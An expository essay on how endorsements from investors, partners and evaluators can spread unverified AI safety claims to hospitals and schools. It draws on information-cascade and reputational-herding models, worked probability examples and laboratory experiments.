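# How endorsements from prestigious actors can spread unverified AI safety claims

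## What an endorsement tells someone who cannot test the system

An endorsement of an AI system is a public act that other people read as approval of the system, such as an investment in the company that makes it, a partnership, a certificate or a favourable evaluation. The endorser is whoever performs the act, even if they didn't mean to approve of anything. For example, a fund that invests in a company because its sales are growing has endorsed the product as soon as a customer takes the investment as a sign that the product is safe. Observers are the people who see the endorsement and have to judge the system. They include buyers, regulators, journalists, users and later investors, and most of them have no good way to test the system themselves.

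Someone who cannot test an AI system usually has to rely on the maker's word. A statement that a system is safe or secure is an unverified safety claim if nobody independent of the maker has checked it against adequate data. A careful company's unverified claims may well be true, but outsiders have trouble finding out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, reports that most third-party assessments rest on public information and publicly available products. Such information rarely shows whether a test result generalises, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad one.

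Hospitals routinely face this problem. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025, and that 88% of those had tools from developers other than themselves or their records vendor. Many hospitals do test what they buy. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, such as software that gives a patient a risk score, had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias. Small and independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate their models. These figures are self-reported by the half of hospitals that replied to the survey, and they don't show how thorough the evaluations were.

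Suppose a hospital is considering software that predicts which inpatients are about to deteriorate. The vendor calls it safe. A famous venture fund has invested, the hospital's records company offers the software in its catalogue, and a university laboratory has published good test results. But a nurse has run the software on one ward for two weeks and watched it miss three patients. The nurse's observation is private evidence, or what economists call a private signal, because one observer knows it and the others do not. How do the endorsements affect what people do with that observation?

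Schools have evidence of this sort too. PhillyVoice's *Schools spend billions on AI, but some officials struggle to figure out* (2026) reports that Janice Mak of Arizona State University heard from a middle school teacher that an AI tool on trial was misreading English learners or marking them down unfairly. Such reports may not reach the people who sign contracts. Gates Foundation's *Buying blind*, a description of a research project, lists vendor demonstrations, peer referrals, cost and brand recognition as the signals that drive school districts' purchases. Peer referrals and brand recognition are other people's opinions.

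### What each kind of endorser checks

Investors mostly check whether a company will make money. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall et al., 2019) reports a survey of almost nine hundred venture capitalists, who fund young companies in return for a share of them. When selecting investments, 95% of firms named the management team as an important factor, 83% the business model, 74% the product and 68% the market. Nearly half ranked the team first. The paper's summary does not list safety as a factor, though "product" could include some of it. The survey predates the current AI boom and covers every industry, so a fund that specialises in AI may look harder. Still, an observer who treats a venture investment as a safety check is probably assuming the investor did work it had little reason to do. Investors and buyers call the checks they make before committing money "due diligence",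 a term that suggests more thorough checking than it requires.

Before making a deal, partners check whether the product fits their own, what the terms are, and who carries the legal risk. There is little direct evidence on how much safety testing figures in these decisions, and the nearest substitute is evidence on what adopters do. PhillyVoice reports that before a school district approves a tool, the vendor usually has to sign a data-handling agreement and answer a security questionnaire, and the district reviews legal and privacy issues. A tool could pass all of these checks and still misread English learners. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* collects remarks that suggest a similar pattern in hospitals' trials of AI scribes, programs that draft clinical notes from a recorded consultation. One clinician recalled that discussions focused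 on pricing, quality, usability and compliance. Others said the trial period was too short to assess the tools before the decision. These individual remarks do not show how common such experiences are.

Third-party evaluators, organisations other than the developer that test an AI system or review the developer's safety work, come closest to checking safety itself, but each runs a stated set of tests with a stated level of access. METR, a research organisation that tests the most advanced models, publishes its terms. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* describes evaluations of "autonomous capabilities", roughly what a model can do when it works on its own, some of them done in partnership with developers. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies provide access and free use of their models. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues want an audit to cover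 deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. A METR report on autonomous capabilities is relevant to part of that list, but it isn't meant to establish whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice.

### How a narrow check becomes a broad one

A system that passed certain tests under certain conditions can come to be described as "safe" without anyone being dishonest. An evaluator reports a result along with its limits. A salesperson or a journalist then repeats the result without the limits, which are long and dull. Someone who hears this version learns only that a respected organisation looked at the system and did not object.

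METR has had to correct the impression that its early work with AI companies amounted to audits. In 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, the organisation METR grew out of, early access to versions of GPT-4. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the version that OpenAI released. They worked under a confidentiality agreement and had no right to disclose their findings outside the company. METR later wrote, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. The confusion arose even though OpenAI had published the limits on access in the document that accompanied GPT-4.

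The word "audit" doesn't tell a reader how thoroughly a system was checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

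Research on financial auditing has measured how the public interprets such checks. Accountants have complained since 1974 of an "expectation gap" between what auditors do and what people think they do. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), from the accountants' professional body ACCA, draws on a survey of 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries. Only 34% chose the correct description of an auditor's role, which is to state an opinion on whether the accounts give a true and fair view. And 55% agreed that if auditors did their job properly, companies would not fail. An audit cannot guarantee that, because a company with accurate accounts can still fail.

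The 34% figure is somewhat unreliable because respondents chose among four descriptions that differed in fine points of wording. Guessing alone would have scored about 25%, and someone who understood audits tolerably well could still have answered wrong. The 55% figure is better evidence because it shows people treating a check on one thing as protection against another, although the wording of the question strongly encouraged a yes. The respondents were members of the public, however, and a hospital's purchasing committee might do better.

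*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a high score on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score does not support the claim, which some have drawn from it, that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. The brief recommends asking what the claim is, what somebody tested, and whether the two match. It is mainly about capability, but the same questions apply to safety claims, and an observer who can get answers to them is much better placed than one who has only the endorser's name.

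### Overruled, unspoken, never received

If the hospital then buys the software and its neighbours do the same, at least three different histories could explain their decisions. From outside, the hospitals appear to have followed famous names despite a warning.

The purchasing committee may have heard about the three patients and overruled the evidence. In that case, its members weighed the nurse's two-week trial against a laboratory's published results and concluded that the ward had been unlucky. They could be right, since three misses on one ward is a small sample. If they are wrong, they weighed the evidence badly, and a remedy has to change how they weigh it. The hospital could have the committee write down its judgment of the trial before it sees who has endorsed the product, or show its members how little each endorser examined.

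Evidence against a system may also go unreported. A nurse may think the software is dangerous but keep quiet because the chief executive has already announced the purchase, and anyone who objects alone and turns out to be wrong will look foolish. Economists call it reputational herding when people go along with others because being wrong alone would hurt their reputation more than being wrong together. Brundage and colleagues cite research in organisational psychology on cohesive teams whose members censor their own doubts, though their concern is staff inside AI companies, not customers. More information about the endorsers would not help this nurse, who already disbelieves them. A confidential way to report what the software misses might help, as might a rule that every ward must file its results.

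The third possibility is that the committee never received any negative evidence. Perhaps nobody ran a trial, the vendor ran one and kept the results, or the contract forbade the hospital to look. FAS's *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* notes that school contracts can limit districts' rights to audit. Outsiders often cannot tell whether hidden results exist. Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* (2025) describes a study in which education companies scored very low on publishing technical details, such as how they test their products. Quay-de la Vallee, a researcher quoted there, said that companies may not make publication a priority, or may never have done the testing, in which case "there's nothing to say". Asking committee members to think independently is useless here because they lack the evidence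 they would need. Somebody has to pay for a test, obtain access, or compel disclosure.

Which of the three cases applies depends on whose position one takes. When the nurse stays silent, the hospital across town never receives the nurse's evidence. A remedy can also turn one kind of case into another. Once a law forces a vendor to publish a failed test, buyers can read the result and overrule it. So a study showing that people defer to endorsers despite holding contrary evidence does not establish that this is what goes wrong in AI purchasing, where hardly anyone may hold such evidence. That is a serious possibility, at least for schools. Bellwether (2026), a US education non-profit, reports that few independent sources evaluate AI tools and that state agencies typically lack the technical capacity to assess vendors' claims in depth.

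### Other reasons people agree

"Herding" means that many people act alike for whatever reason, and an information cascade is one possible reason. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a situation in which the best choice for someone who has watched others act is to follow them regardless of their own information. Once a cascade starts, new choices add nothing to what the public knows. It is a special case of evidence being overruled, in which everyone reasons correctly but the group can still end up wrong.

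The same paper lists the rival explanations for agreement. People may have shared their evidence, by talking or by reading the same test, which leads them towards the right answer if the communication is credible and costs nothing. They may fear sanctions on dissenters. They may gain from using what others use, as when a product works better because others have it. Or they may like to conform.

Hospitals' reasons for adopting predictive AI are easy to mistake for one another. Chang and colleagues found that 90% of hospitals with the market-leading records system used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 50% of hospitals with any other system. The gap could reflect deference to a prestigious vendor, but it could equally arise because the leading vendor's models are easier to switch on or because its customers are bigger and richer.

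Purchases alone will not show which of these explanations applies. The theory paper *Conformity Concerns* shows that once the reputational penalty for standing out is large enough, each person's decision stops depending on their private information, so the public learns nothing new from it. The same is true in a cascade. The explanations may become easier to tell apart over time. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that cascades are fragile because they rest on little information, so a small amount of contrary public news can reverse them, whereas agreement based on sanctions, shared gains or a taste for conformity tends to grow stronger. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that most real applications involve a mix of causes.

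Deferring to an endorser is often the correct thing to do. According to the 2021 review, people learn from others because others often have valuable information, and an evaluator with weeks of inside access may well know more than a nurse with one ward. Hospitals and schools also could not all repeat the evaluator's work. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit of good audits that buyers could rely on a shared assessment instead of making their own. Deference goes wrong when the endorser's knowledge concerns something else, such as the size of the market, or when the endorser was also following somebody. The second problem occurs among investors. Other investors had referred about 20% of deals in Gornall's survey, so five funds backing one company may amount to fewer than five independent opinions.

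Formal models can help calculate how much weight an endorsement deserves against a failed test, and laboratory experiments can check whether people give it that weight. Finance and science have longer records of the effects of prestige than AI does. For AI, there are case reports on products such as the Evolv weapons scanner, the record of outside evaluation at the leading developers, and trials of remedies, most of them borrowed from other fields.

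## Formal models of when an endorsement outweighs private evidence

### The binary model

In the 1992 cascade model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. They could be buyers considering a piece of AI software that is, at the outset, equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each buyer runs one private test, which is right with the same probability *p*, above one half, for everyone, and the buyers' errors are independent. Buyers see what all the earlier buyers did but not their test results. Everyone reasons correctly, and nobody gains anything by agreeing with the others.

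The first buyer has only a test to go on, so they adopt after a good result and reject after a bad one. The second buyer can therefore work out the first buyer's test result from their choice. If the first buyer adopted, the second adopts after a good result and tosses a coin after a bad one, because the two results cancel out.

If the first two buyers both adopted, the third knows that the first had a good result and that the second probably did too. Together these outweigh one bad result, so the third buyer adopts regardless of their own test result. The fourth buyer understands this, so they learn nothing from the third buyer's decision and face the same choice, as does every later buyer. Two early rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If the first two buyers disagree, the third is in the same position as the first.

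Cascades start quickly. The chance that none has begun after *n* people is (*p* − *p*²)^(*n*/2) for even *n*, which is less than 0.1% after ten people even if each test is barely better than a coin toss. The chance that the group eventually settles on the right answer is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], or about 75% when each test is right 70% of the time. A thousand buyers would therefore be wrong about one time in four, although their thousand results, if pooled, would almost certainly give the right answer. If undecided people follow their own test instead of tossing a coin, as Bikhchandani and colleagues assume in their 2021 survey, the 75% rises to 84.5%.

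Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, arrived at the same idea independently and illustrated it with two restaurants. Diners start out thinking there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better than restaurant B. Of 100 diners, 99 have private information that favours B, but the one whose information favours A arrives first and picks A. The second diner's information cancels out the first's, so the second diner relies on the initial odds and also picks A. The second diner would have picked A with either kind of information, so the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. The same reasoning applies to every later diner, and all 100 eat at A.

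Banerjee calls the harm that the second diner does to everybody else a "herd externality". If that diner had gone to B anyway, the third would have known why and followed, as would everyone after. Diners who didn't yet know their places in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. But once a diner is standing outside the restaurants, copying is sensible. In both models, people can herd without being foolish or afraid.

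### When the best-informed person goes first

An endorser usually acts earlier than the other people in the line, and observers think the endorser knows more. Bikhchandani and colleagues model such people as "fashion leaders". If the person with the most accurate information decides first, everyone else follows, since no single observer's evidence is strong enough to outweigh the leader's. Bikhchandani and colleagues also proved that when the others are all equally accurate, everyone from the third person on is better off with a leader slightly less accurate than the others than with one slightly more accurate.

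*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that shows how large this effect can be. The formula describes an AI prediction that everybody sees before judging a news story, but the mathematics is the same for any opinion that everybody sees first. Suppose each observer is right 70% of the time. If the leader is right 71% of the time, everybody copies the leader, so the group is also right 71% of the time. If the leader is right 69% of the time, the first observer's own evidence slightly outweighs the leader's opinion, so the observer acts on that evidence and reveals it to others. The group is then right about 80% of the time, about nine points more than with the more accurate leader.

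A much more accurate leader is still worth following. In this example, the group does best by copying the leader if the leader is right more than 84.5% of the time. Someone who sees two independent tests agree, each right 70% of the time, should be equally confident, so the leader's judgment has to be at least as strong as the evidence from two agreeing observers. The threshold is higher if following a mistaken leader is worse than overruling a correct one. If it is five times as bad, the same formula gives a threshold of about 96%.

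Groups might therefore do better if the least informed people decided first and the best informed last. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest this but doubt that this order would arise on its own, because well-informed people have the least to gain from waiting. The 2021 survey describes a model by Zhang in which people choose when to act and don't know how accurate the others are. Everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, then immediately copies that person. Some institutions impose the opposite order. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. Some modern courts, including those of the US Navy, do something similar.

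These results assume that observers know how accurate the leader is and that the leader was trying to answer the same question as the observers. Both assumptions may be false when the leader is a venture fund backing an AI company.

### A worked example

The weight of an endorsement depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the endorsement is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. An observer combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying the initial odds that the system is safe by the likelihood ratio of each piece.

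Suppose half of all systems are safe, so the starting odds are 1. An endorser who is right 80% of the time approves 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. Each observer's own test is right 70% of the time, so a bad result turns up for 30% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones and has a likelihood ratio of 3/7. An observer who sees the endorsement and gets a bad result has odds of 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7, which means a 63% chance that the system is safe. If the observer's only goal is to be right as often as possible, they should adopt the system despite their own test.

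| What the observer knows | Odds that the system is safe | Chance that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| One endorsement | 4 | 80% |
| One endorsement and one good result | 9.3 | 90% |
| One endorsement and one bad result | 1.7 | 63% |
| One endorsement and two bad results | 0.73 | 42% |
| One endorsement from a lenient, paid endorser and one bad result | 0.68 | 40% |
| Three copied endorsements, counted as independent, and one bad result | 27 | 96% |

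Two bad results would change an observer's decision, but each observer has only one result and can't see anyone else's. The endorser approves one unsafe system in five, and everyone then adopts it. Among eleven observers, seven or eight will typically have a bad result when they adopt the system, but nobody can tell this from their decisions.

The endorser is wrong 20% of the time. If observers ignored the endorser, ran their own tests and took a majority vote, a group of three would be wrong about 22% of the time, a group of five 16%, and a group of eleven 8%. Observers could also do better than the endorser without a vote. By the formula of Lu and colleagues, if they all treated the endorsement as slightly weaker evidence than their own tests, the group would settle on the right answer 83% of the time instead of 80%. But no individual has a reason to discount the endorsement, since following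 the endorser gives each of them the best chance of being right.

The conclusion changes if the endorser is lenient. Suppose the maker pays the endorser, who approves 95% of safe systems but also 60% of unsafe ones. This endorsement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, so one bad result outweighs it. An endorser who approves 95% of safe systems would have to approve fewer than 41% of unsafe ones for the endorsement to outweigh one bad result. A refusal from the lenient endorser would be stronger evidence than an approval. Only 5% of safe systems are refused, compared with 40% of unsafe ones, so people who learn of a refusal should divide the odds that the system is safe by eight.

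An investor's endorsement can be even weaker evidence. If a fund looks only at sales growth, and sales of unsafe products grow as fast as sales of safe ones, then its investment has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the product is safe.

Copying is a separate problem. If two more funds invest only because the first one did, their decisions add no evidence, so the likelihood ratio of all three endorsements together is still 4. An observer who takes them for independent opinions will multiply the three ratios and get 64. That observer would need five bad results to change their mind, when two should be enough.

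So far the observer has adopted whenever the system was more likely safe than not. That bar is too low for software that could hurt patients. Suppose instead that observers adopt only when they are at least 90% sure the system is safe. An endorsement alone makes them only 80% sure, but adding a good result from their own test brings them to just 90%. Their own test therefore matters again, and later observers can learn from their decision. When each observer in the line applies this rule, about 11% of the unsafe systems that the endorser approved end in a cascade of adoption, compared with all of them under the lower bar. But about 38% of the safe systems that the endorser approved end in a cascade of rejection. Whether the higher bar is better depends on how harmful the software could be and how much good it would do.

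### How cascades break

Even after a thousand adoptions in the worked example, the only public evidence that the system is safe is still the one endorsement, which puts the odds of safety at 4 to 1. If somebody then publishes a failed test that is as reliable as one observer's, the odds fall to 1.7 to 1. The next observer who gets a bad result will put the chance of safety at 42% and decline to adopt the system, so people's decisions start to reflect their own evidence again.

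Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that public evidence can break a long-running cascade even if it is slightly weaker than one person's private evidence. They also calculated that, when each person's evidence is right 75% of the time and none is made public, the 1,000th person has a .81 chance of finding a correct cascade under way. The chance rises to .86 if one piece of evidence of that quality becomes public, on average, for every 1,000 people, and to .98 if ten pieces do.

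These figures are encouraging, since ten published test results per thousand buyers seems like a small number. But the results have to be independent of one another and of everything that came before, so ten results from the same flawed test would not have the same effect. Someone must also be willing to publish bad results as readily as good ones, and people must know that most adopters were copying others.

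Public evidence always helps once a cascade has begun, but weak evidence released before anyone has decided can make some people worse off. If a preliminary test were right 71% of the time, everyone would follow it, just as they would follow the 71% leader described above, and their choices would not reveal their own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it is by no means clear whether health authorities should rush to release noisy findings. Publishing a developer's early, weak safety results might cause the same problem.

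A well-informed person who arrives late can also overturn a cascade. Suppose a hospital whose expert team is right 90% of the time finds the endorsed system unsafe and rejects it. If the other observers know the team's accuracy, the odds that the system is safe fall from 4 to 4/9. An observer with a good result would then still adopt it, but only narrowly, and an observer with a bad result would not. Observers who don't know the team's accuracy can also learn from the rejection. As the 2021 survey explains, if everyone is rational, a person who goes against the crowd must have had unusually strong evidence.

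Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible real case of a mistaken cascade that corrected itself. In a New Mexico village, 84 growers had the chance to plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers using it rose from zero to 60% between 1945 and 1947, then fell to 3% within two years because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The example is imperfect because the villagers had eaten the corn by then, which gave them much more evidence than the small public release of information in the theorem. Users of an AI system may have no such direct experience of a rare but serious failure.

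### When people can still learn the truth

As the 2021 survey explains, Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that whether a group eventually reaches the right answer depends on how strong one person's evidence can be. If there is always some chance, however small, that a person will receive evidence strong enough to overcome any amount of contrary belief, the group eventually settles on the right answer, because sooner or later somebody gets such evidence and acts on it. If the strength of private evidence is limited, as in the binary model, where a single test is never decisive, the group can stay wrong forever.

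A two-week trial of an AI tool on one ward is weak evidence, while a demonstration that anyone can repeat, such as a prompt that reliably makes a chatbot recommend a fatal dose, is about as strong as evidence gets. Cascades should therefore be easier to sustain when failures are statistical, like missed patients or unfair marks, than when one failure settles the matter. This is an inference from the theorem, however, and the theorem may be less informative in practice than it seems. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that nobody could tell from data whether decisive evidence is extremely rare or nonexistent, and that learning can be so slow that the difference hardly matters.

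Uncertainty about the endorser can also keep a cascade going. The survey describes a 2021 model by Chen in which people don't know how well informed the others were and dislike that uncertainty. They worry that the people they would be contradicting might have known a great deal, so they may go along with the crowd even if decisive evidence sometimes turns up. An observer who doesn't know what a famous fund checked, and assumes it was thorough, seems to be in much the same position.

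The cascade result also depends on people having only a few choices. A buyer who either adopts or rejects reveals very little about how confident they are. If buyers published their estimate of the chance that the system is safe, each test result would change that estimate slightly, and later buyers could infer the evidence from it. Under fairly general conditions, people who can observe such finely graded actions eventually learn the truth.

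Some choices are less finely graded than they look. An investor can put in any amount, but investors who think a company is mildly unsafe and those who think it is a disaster both invest nothing. Adding a middle option doesn't always help. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that an attractive intermediate choice can make cascades start sooner, because people settle on it without using their own evidence. For a hospital, "run a small pilot" might be such a choice.

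The binary model may be too optimistic in assuming that everyone sees rejections as well as adoptions. Companies announce their investors and customers, but rarely who turned them down. The survey describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see how many others have adopted, but not how many declined, and don't know their own place in line. In this model, a cascade of rejection can never start, while in a large population a cascade of adoption becomes almost certain whether or not the product is good. People who have some idea of how late they are in line can do better, since they can ask why so few others have adopted.

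### Going along to protect a reputation

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models reputational herding among managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market. Reputational herding might also keep a nurse who has doubts quiet.

In one model, two managers choose in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Smart managers get useful information, and tend to get the same information as each other, while dumb managers get noise. If the two managers make different choices, employers suspect that at least one of them is dumb. If they make the same choice and both turn out to be wrong, employers may decide that they were smart but unlucky. The second manager therefore has a reason to copy the first even when their own information points the other way.

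Reputational herding differs from a cascade mainly in that people may privately disbelieve what they endorse. In the worked example of a cascade, an observer who adopts after a bad result thinks the system is probably safe and would say so in a confidential survey. Someone protecting their reputation might put the chance of safety at 30% and adopt anyway. Confidential voting should therefore change what people do under reputational herding but not in a cascade. Changing how employers reward people, such as by giving credit for a correct warning that nobody else made, should also affect reputational herding.

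The two theories also differ for groups of two. Banerjee notes that reputation can lead even two people astray. In his own model, two people acting in sequence do as well as their information allows, because there is no later person to lose anything when the second copies the first.

Concern for reputation can also undermine remedies that work against a cascade. One such remedy is to have junior people speak first, so that they share their evidence before hearing from the experts. According to the 2021 survey, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that this order can work badly when people care about seeming well informed, because a junior person may simply say what they expect the senior person to say.

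### When nobody checks

In the models so far, everyone gets some private evidence for free, but in reality someone has to pay for the test. When Bikhchandani and colleagues add this cost to the simple version of the model, only the first person runs a test and everyone else copies that person, no matter how small the cost is.

In the worked example, once the endorser has approved the system, an observer will adopt it whether their own test goes well or badly. The test cannot change the decision, so it has no value to the observer. Testing becomes useful only if the observer is willing to run two tests and reject the system if both go badly. That would raise the chance of a correct decision from 80% to 82.6%, which may not justify paying for two tests. Relying on other people's due diligence can therefore be reasonable for each observer and still leave a whole industry depending on one check.

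Letting observers ask the people before them for their reasons doesn't necessarily help. If asking takes even a little effort, at some point an observer does better by copying the last person than by asking, and the group may still end up wrong.

An endorsement can even make observers less accurate. Suppose the endorser's verdict reaches them reversed one time in five, perhaps because a journalist misunderstood it. The verdict they hear is then right 68% of the time. Their own test would be right 70% of the time, but if the extra two percentage points are worth less to them than the test costs, they will skip it and rely on the verdict they heard. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest this as one explanation of groupthink, in which groups make decisions that their members would have avoided on their own.

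After a cascade, buyers' files would be full of bad results that nobody had acted on, and publishing them would solve the problem. The theory predicts that if checking is costly, buyers would have no results to publish. A law that made them share results would then accomplish nothing, whereas a subsidy for testing might accomplish a lot.

The kind of check people can buy also matters. In *False Cascades and the Cost of Truth* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025), people can pay for an investigation that may produce proof anyone can verify. The investigation never produces false proof, but it may miss proof that exists. The investigator may earn a reward for publishing the proof. A wrong cascade is more likely to break when investigations are cheap and often succeed, or when the reward is large.

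Suppose an investigation could prove that the endorsed system has a serious flaw. An observer with one bad result puts the chance of a flaw at 37%. If the investigation finds half of all real flaws, it has about an 18% chance of finding one and preventing a mistake. So the observer might pay a fair amount for a serious investigation, despite having no use for another 70% test. Many cheap, superficial tests may be worth less than one expensive attempt to break the system.

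Cheredina and Lukyanov make the strong assumption that there are no false alarms, which suits some claims better than others. A tester can prove that a scanner misses a particular knife by carrying the knife through it. Proving that a tutoring program slightly lowers the marks of English learners is much harder.

### Counting one opinion many times

Redundancy neglect is the mistake of treating copied endorsements as independent opinions, such as counting three copaies of one endorsement as three opinions. The 2021 survey describes an extreme case, a model by Eyster and Rabin (2010) in which everybody assumes that each person before them relied only on private evidence. People's actions in the model are finely graded, so rational people would have learned the truth.

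The errors build up fast. The second person correctly combines the first person's evidence with their own. The third treats the first two actions as independent, although the second already reflects the first, and so counts the first person's evidence twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. If that evidence happened to be misleading, later people become nearly certain of something false.

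In a cascade, people's confidence stays modest, but with redundancy neglect it rises with the number of people who agree. In the worked example, an observer who counted ten copied endorsements as independent would need 17 bad results to outweigh them, while one who counted them correctly would still need only two. Publishing one failed test might end a cascade, but it would barely reduce the confidence of an observer who neglects redundancy. Showing that observer that all ten endorsements came from the same source would probably work better.

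People can also discount agreement too much. The survey describes a model by Bohren (2016) in which some people copy, others decide independently, and everyone has a belief about how common copying is. If that belief is roughly right, people who watch others eventually choose correctly. If they greatly underestimate copying, they may become certain of the wrong answer. If they greatly overestimate it, they never settle on an answer, because a few independent decisions can overturn any consensus. A campaign that taught buyers to ignore all endorsements could therefore keep them from settling on the right answer.

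People who are overconfident in their own evidence can help the group, because they act on that evidence when they ought to copy others, and everyone who decides later benefits from seeing what they do. A nurse who overrates a two-week trial may make worse decisions than her colleagues and still help the group more than any of them.

Data on how confident the buyers were, and whether their confidence grew as more people joined, would help distinguish redundancy neglect from a cascade. Laboratory experiments can measure both directly because the experimenter controls what each person sees.

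### Many people, one AI signal

Recent work applies these models to AI systems that give many people the same advice. If every buyer asked the same chatbot whether a vendor's product is safe, for instance, their agreement would look like separate judgments even though it came from one answer.

In the model of Lu and colleagues, each person sees the same AI prediction and the decisions of earlier people. If people know that the AI is at least as accurate as an individual, everyone follows it from the start. Their decisions then reveal none of their private evidence, and the crowd is wrong whenever the AI is wrong. An outside observer who counts each person as an independent witness will overstate the evidence, and the overstatement grows as more people join.

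People who are more accurate than the AI can correct some of its errors, but they also overturn some of its correct answers. Making the AI more accurate is not a pure gain for the crowd, because people stop correcting it once it is more accurate than they are. Lu and colleagues suggest giving different people different AI predictions so that the errors vary, which kept the crowd better informed in their simulations. When they fitted the model to people's judgments of news stories, the average person gave the AI only about half as much weight as their own impression, so real crowds may defer less than the theory implies.

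*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models a case in which only some people consult the same AI, the rest rely on independent evidence, and observers can't tell who did which. A run of identical decisions could reflect several independent findings or one AI answer repeated. Sensible observers will therefore give such a run less weight and keep using their own evidence for longer. But the shared answer also makes long runs more common. If the AI is less accurate than independent evidence and more than half of people use it, wrong cascades become more likely than they would be without it.

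With a very accurate AI, the crowd ends up exactly as reliable as the AI, however many people use it. When independent evidence is right 70% of the time, this happens once the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time. Between 70% and 84.5%, a more accurate AI can make a wrong cascade more likely. In one of Wang's examples, where a tenth of people use the AI, tiny improvements in its accuracy raise the chance of a wrong cascade by about three percentage points at one level of accuracy and four at another. This happens because the number of further decisions needed to settle the matter changes in whole steps, so at certain points a slightly better AI leads the crowd to settle after less independent evidence. The endorser in the worked example, who is right 80% of the time, would fall in this range if observers consulted the endorser privately.

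An AI's advice may also be based on the beliefs of the people it advises. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models an AI that combines a population's current beliefs into a single output, which people then use to update their beliefs. The paper counts the AI as harmful if it moves the eventual consensus further from what people would believe if they had pooled all their private evidence. Such a loop could recirculate an endorsement. If a chatbot has learned that a product is safe from hundreds of articles that all relied on one investor's announcement, a buyer who asks the chatbot for a second opinion gets a repetition of the investor's opinion.

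## Laboratory experiments on private evidence, advice and labels

When someone makes a real purchase, it is hard to tell how strong their private evidence was, and so whether they should have followed it. Experimenters avoid this problem by supplying the evidence themselves. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) used two urns. One held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held two *b* balls and one *a*. The experimenters picked an urn without saying which. People took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and earned money for a correct guess.

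A single draw indicates the correct urn two times in three, so this is the binary cascade model with *p* = 2/3. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made one possible.

### How often people ignore their own evidence

Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran a closely related game with 54 students and 55 professionals from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade. In 441 of the 1,647 decisions, a perfect reasoner would have gone against their own draw. The players did so in 245 of those cases, or 56%. In just under a quarter of those 245, they followed the crowd to the wrong urn.

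The professionals trusted their own evidence more than the students did. They ignored their own draw in 49% of the cases where they should have, compared with 61% for students, and they joined significantly fewer cascades on the wrong urn. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite this experiment in their 2021 survey as an example of financial professionals copying other people's mistakes, which some of them did, though less often than the students.

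Alevy and colleagues also changed the urns in some sessions by adding four *a* balls to each. Drawing an *a* ball was then weak evidence, because both urns held many of them, and a single *b* outweighed as many as three *a* draws. Simply counting the draws on each side could therefore give the wrong answer. When counting gave the right answer, students and professionals both chose correctly 76% of the time. When it gave the wrong answer, the figure fell to 49% for students and 42% for professionals. Approval from an endorser who approves nearly everything is similarly weak evidence, and people may let three such approvals outweigh one failed test that should count for more.

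How far a player should trust earlier guesses depends on how well the earlier players reasoned. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, accounted for this by pooling 13 experiments and estimating which choice paid better in each situation. When following others paid better but meant contradicting their own draw, people followed less than half the time. By Weizsäcker's calculation, they earned 53% of the money on offer in those situations, only slightly more than random guessing would have earned.

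The average person went against their own evidence only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. Someone who weighed all the evidence properly would do so at any odds above 1 to 1. In the basic urn game, a third player who draws a *b* ball after two guesses of A faces odds of 2 to 1 at best, which may be why only about half of the players follow the earlier guesses.

### What this means for endorsements

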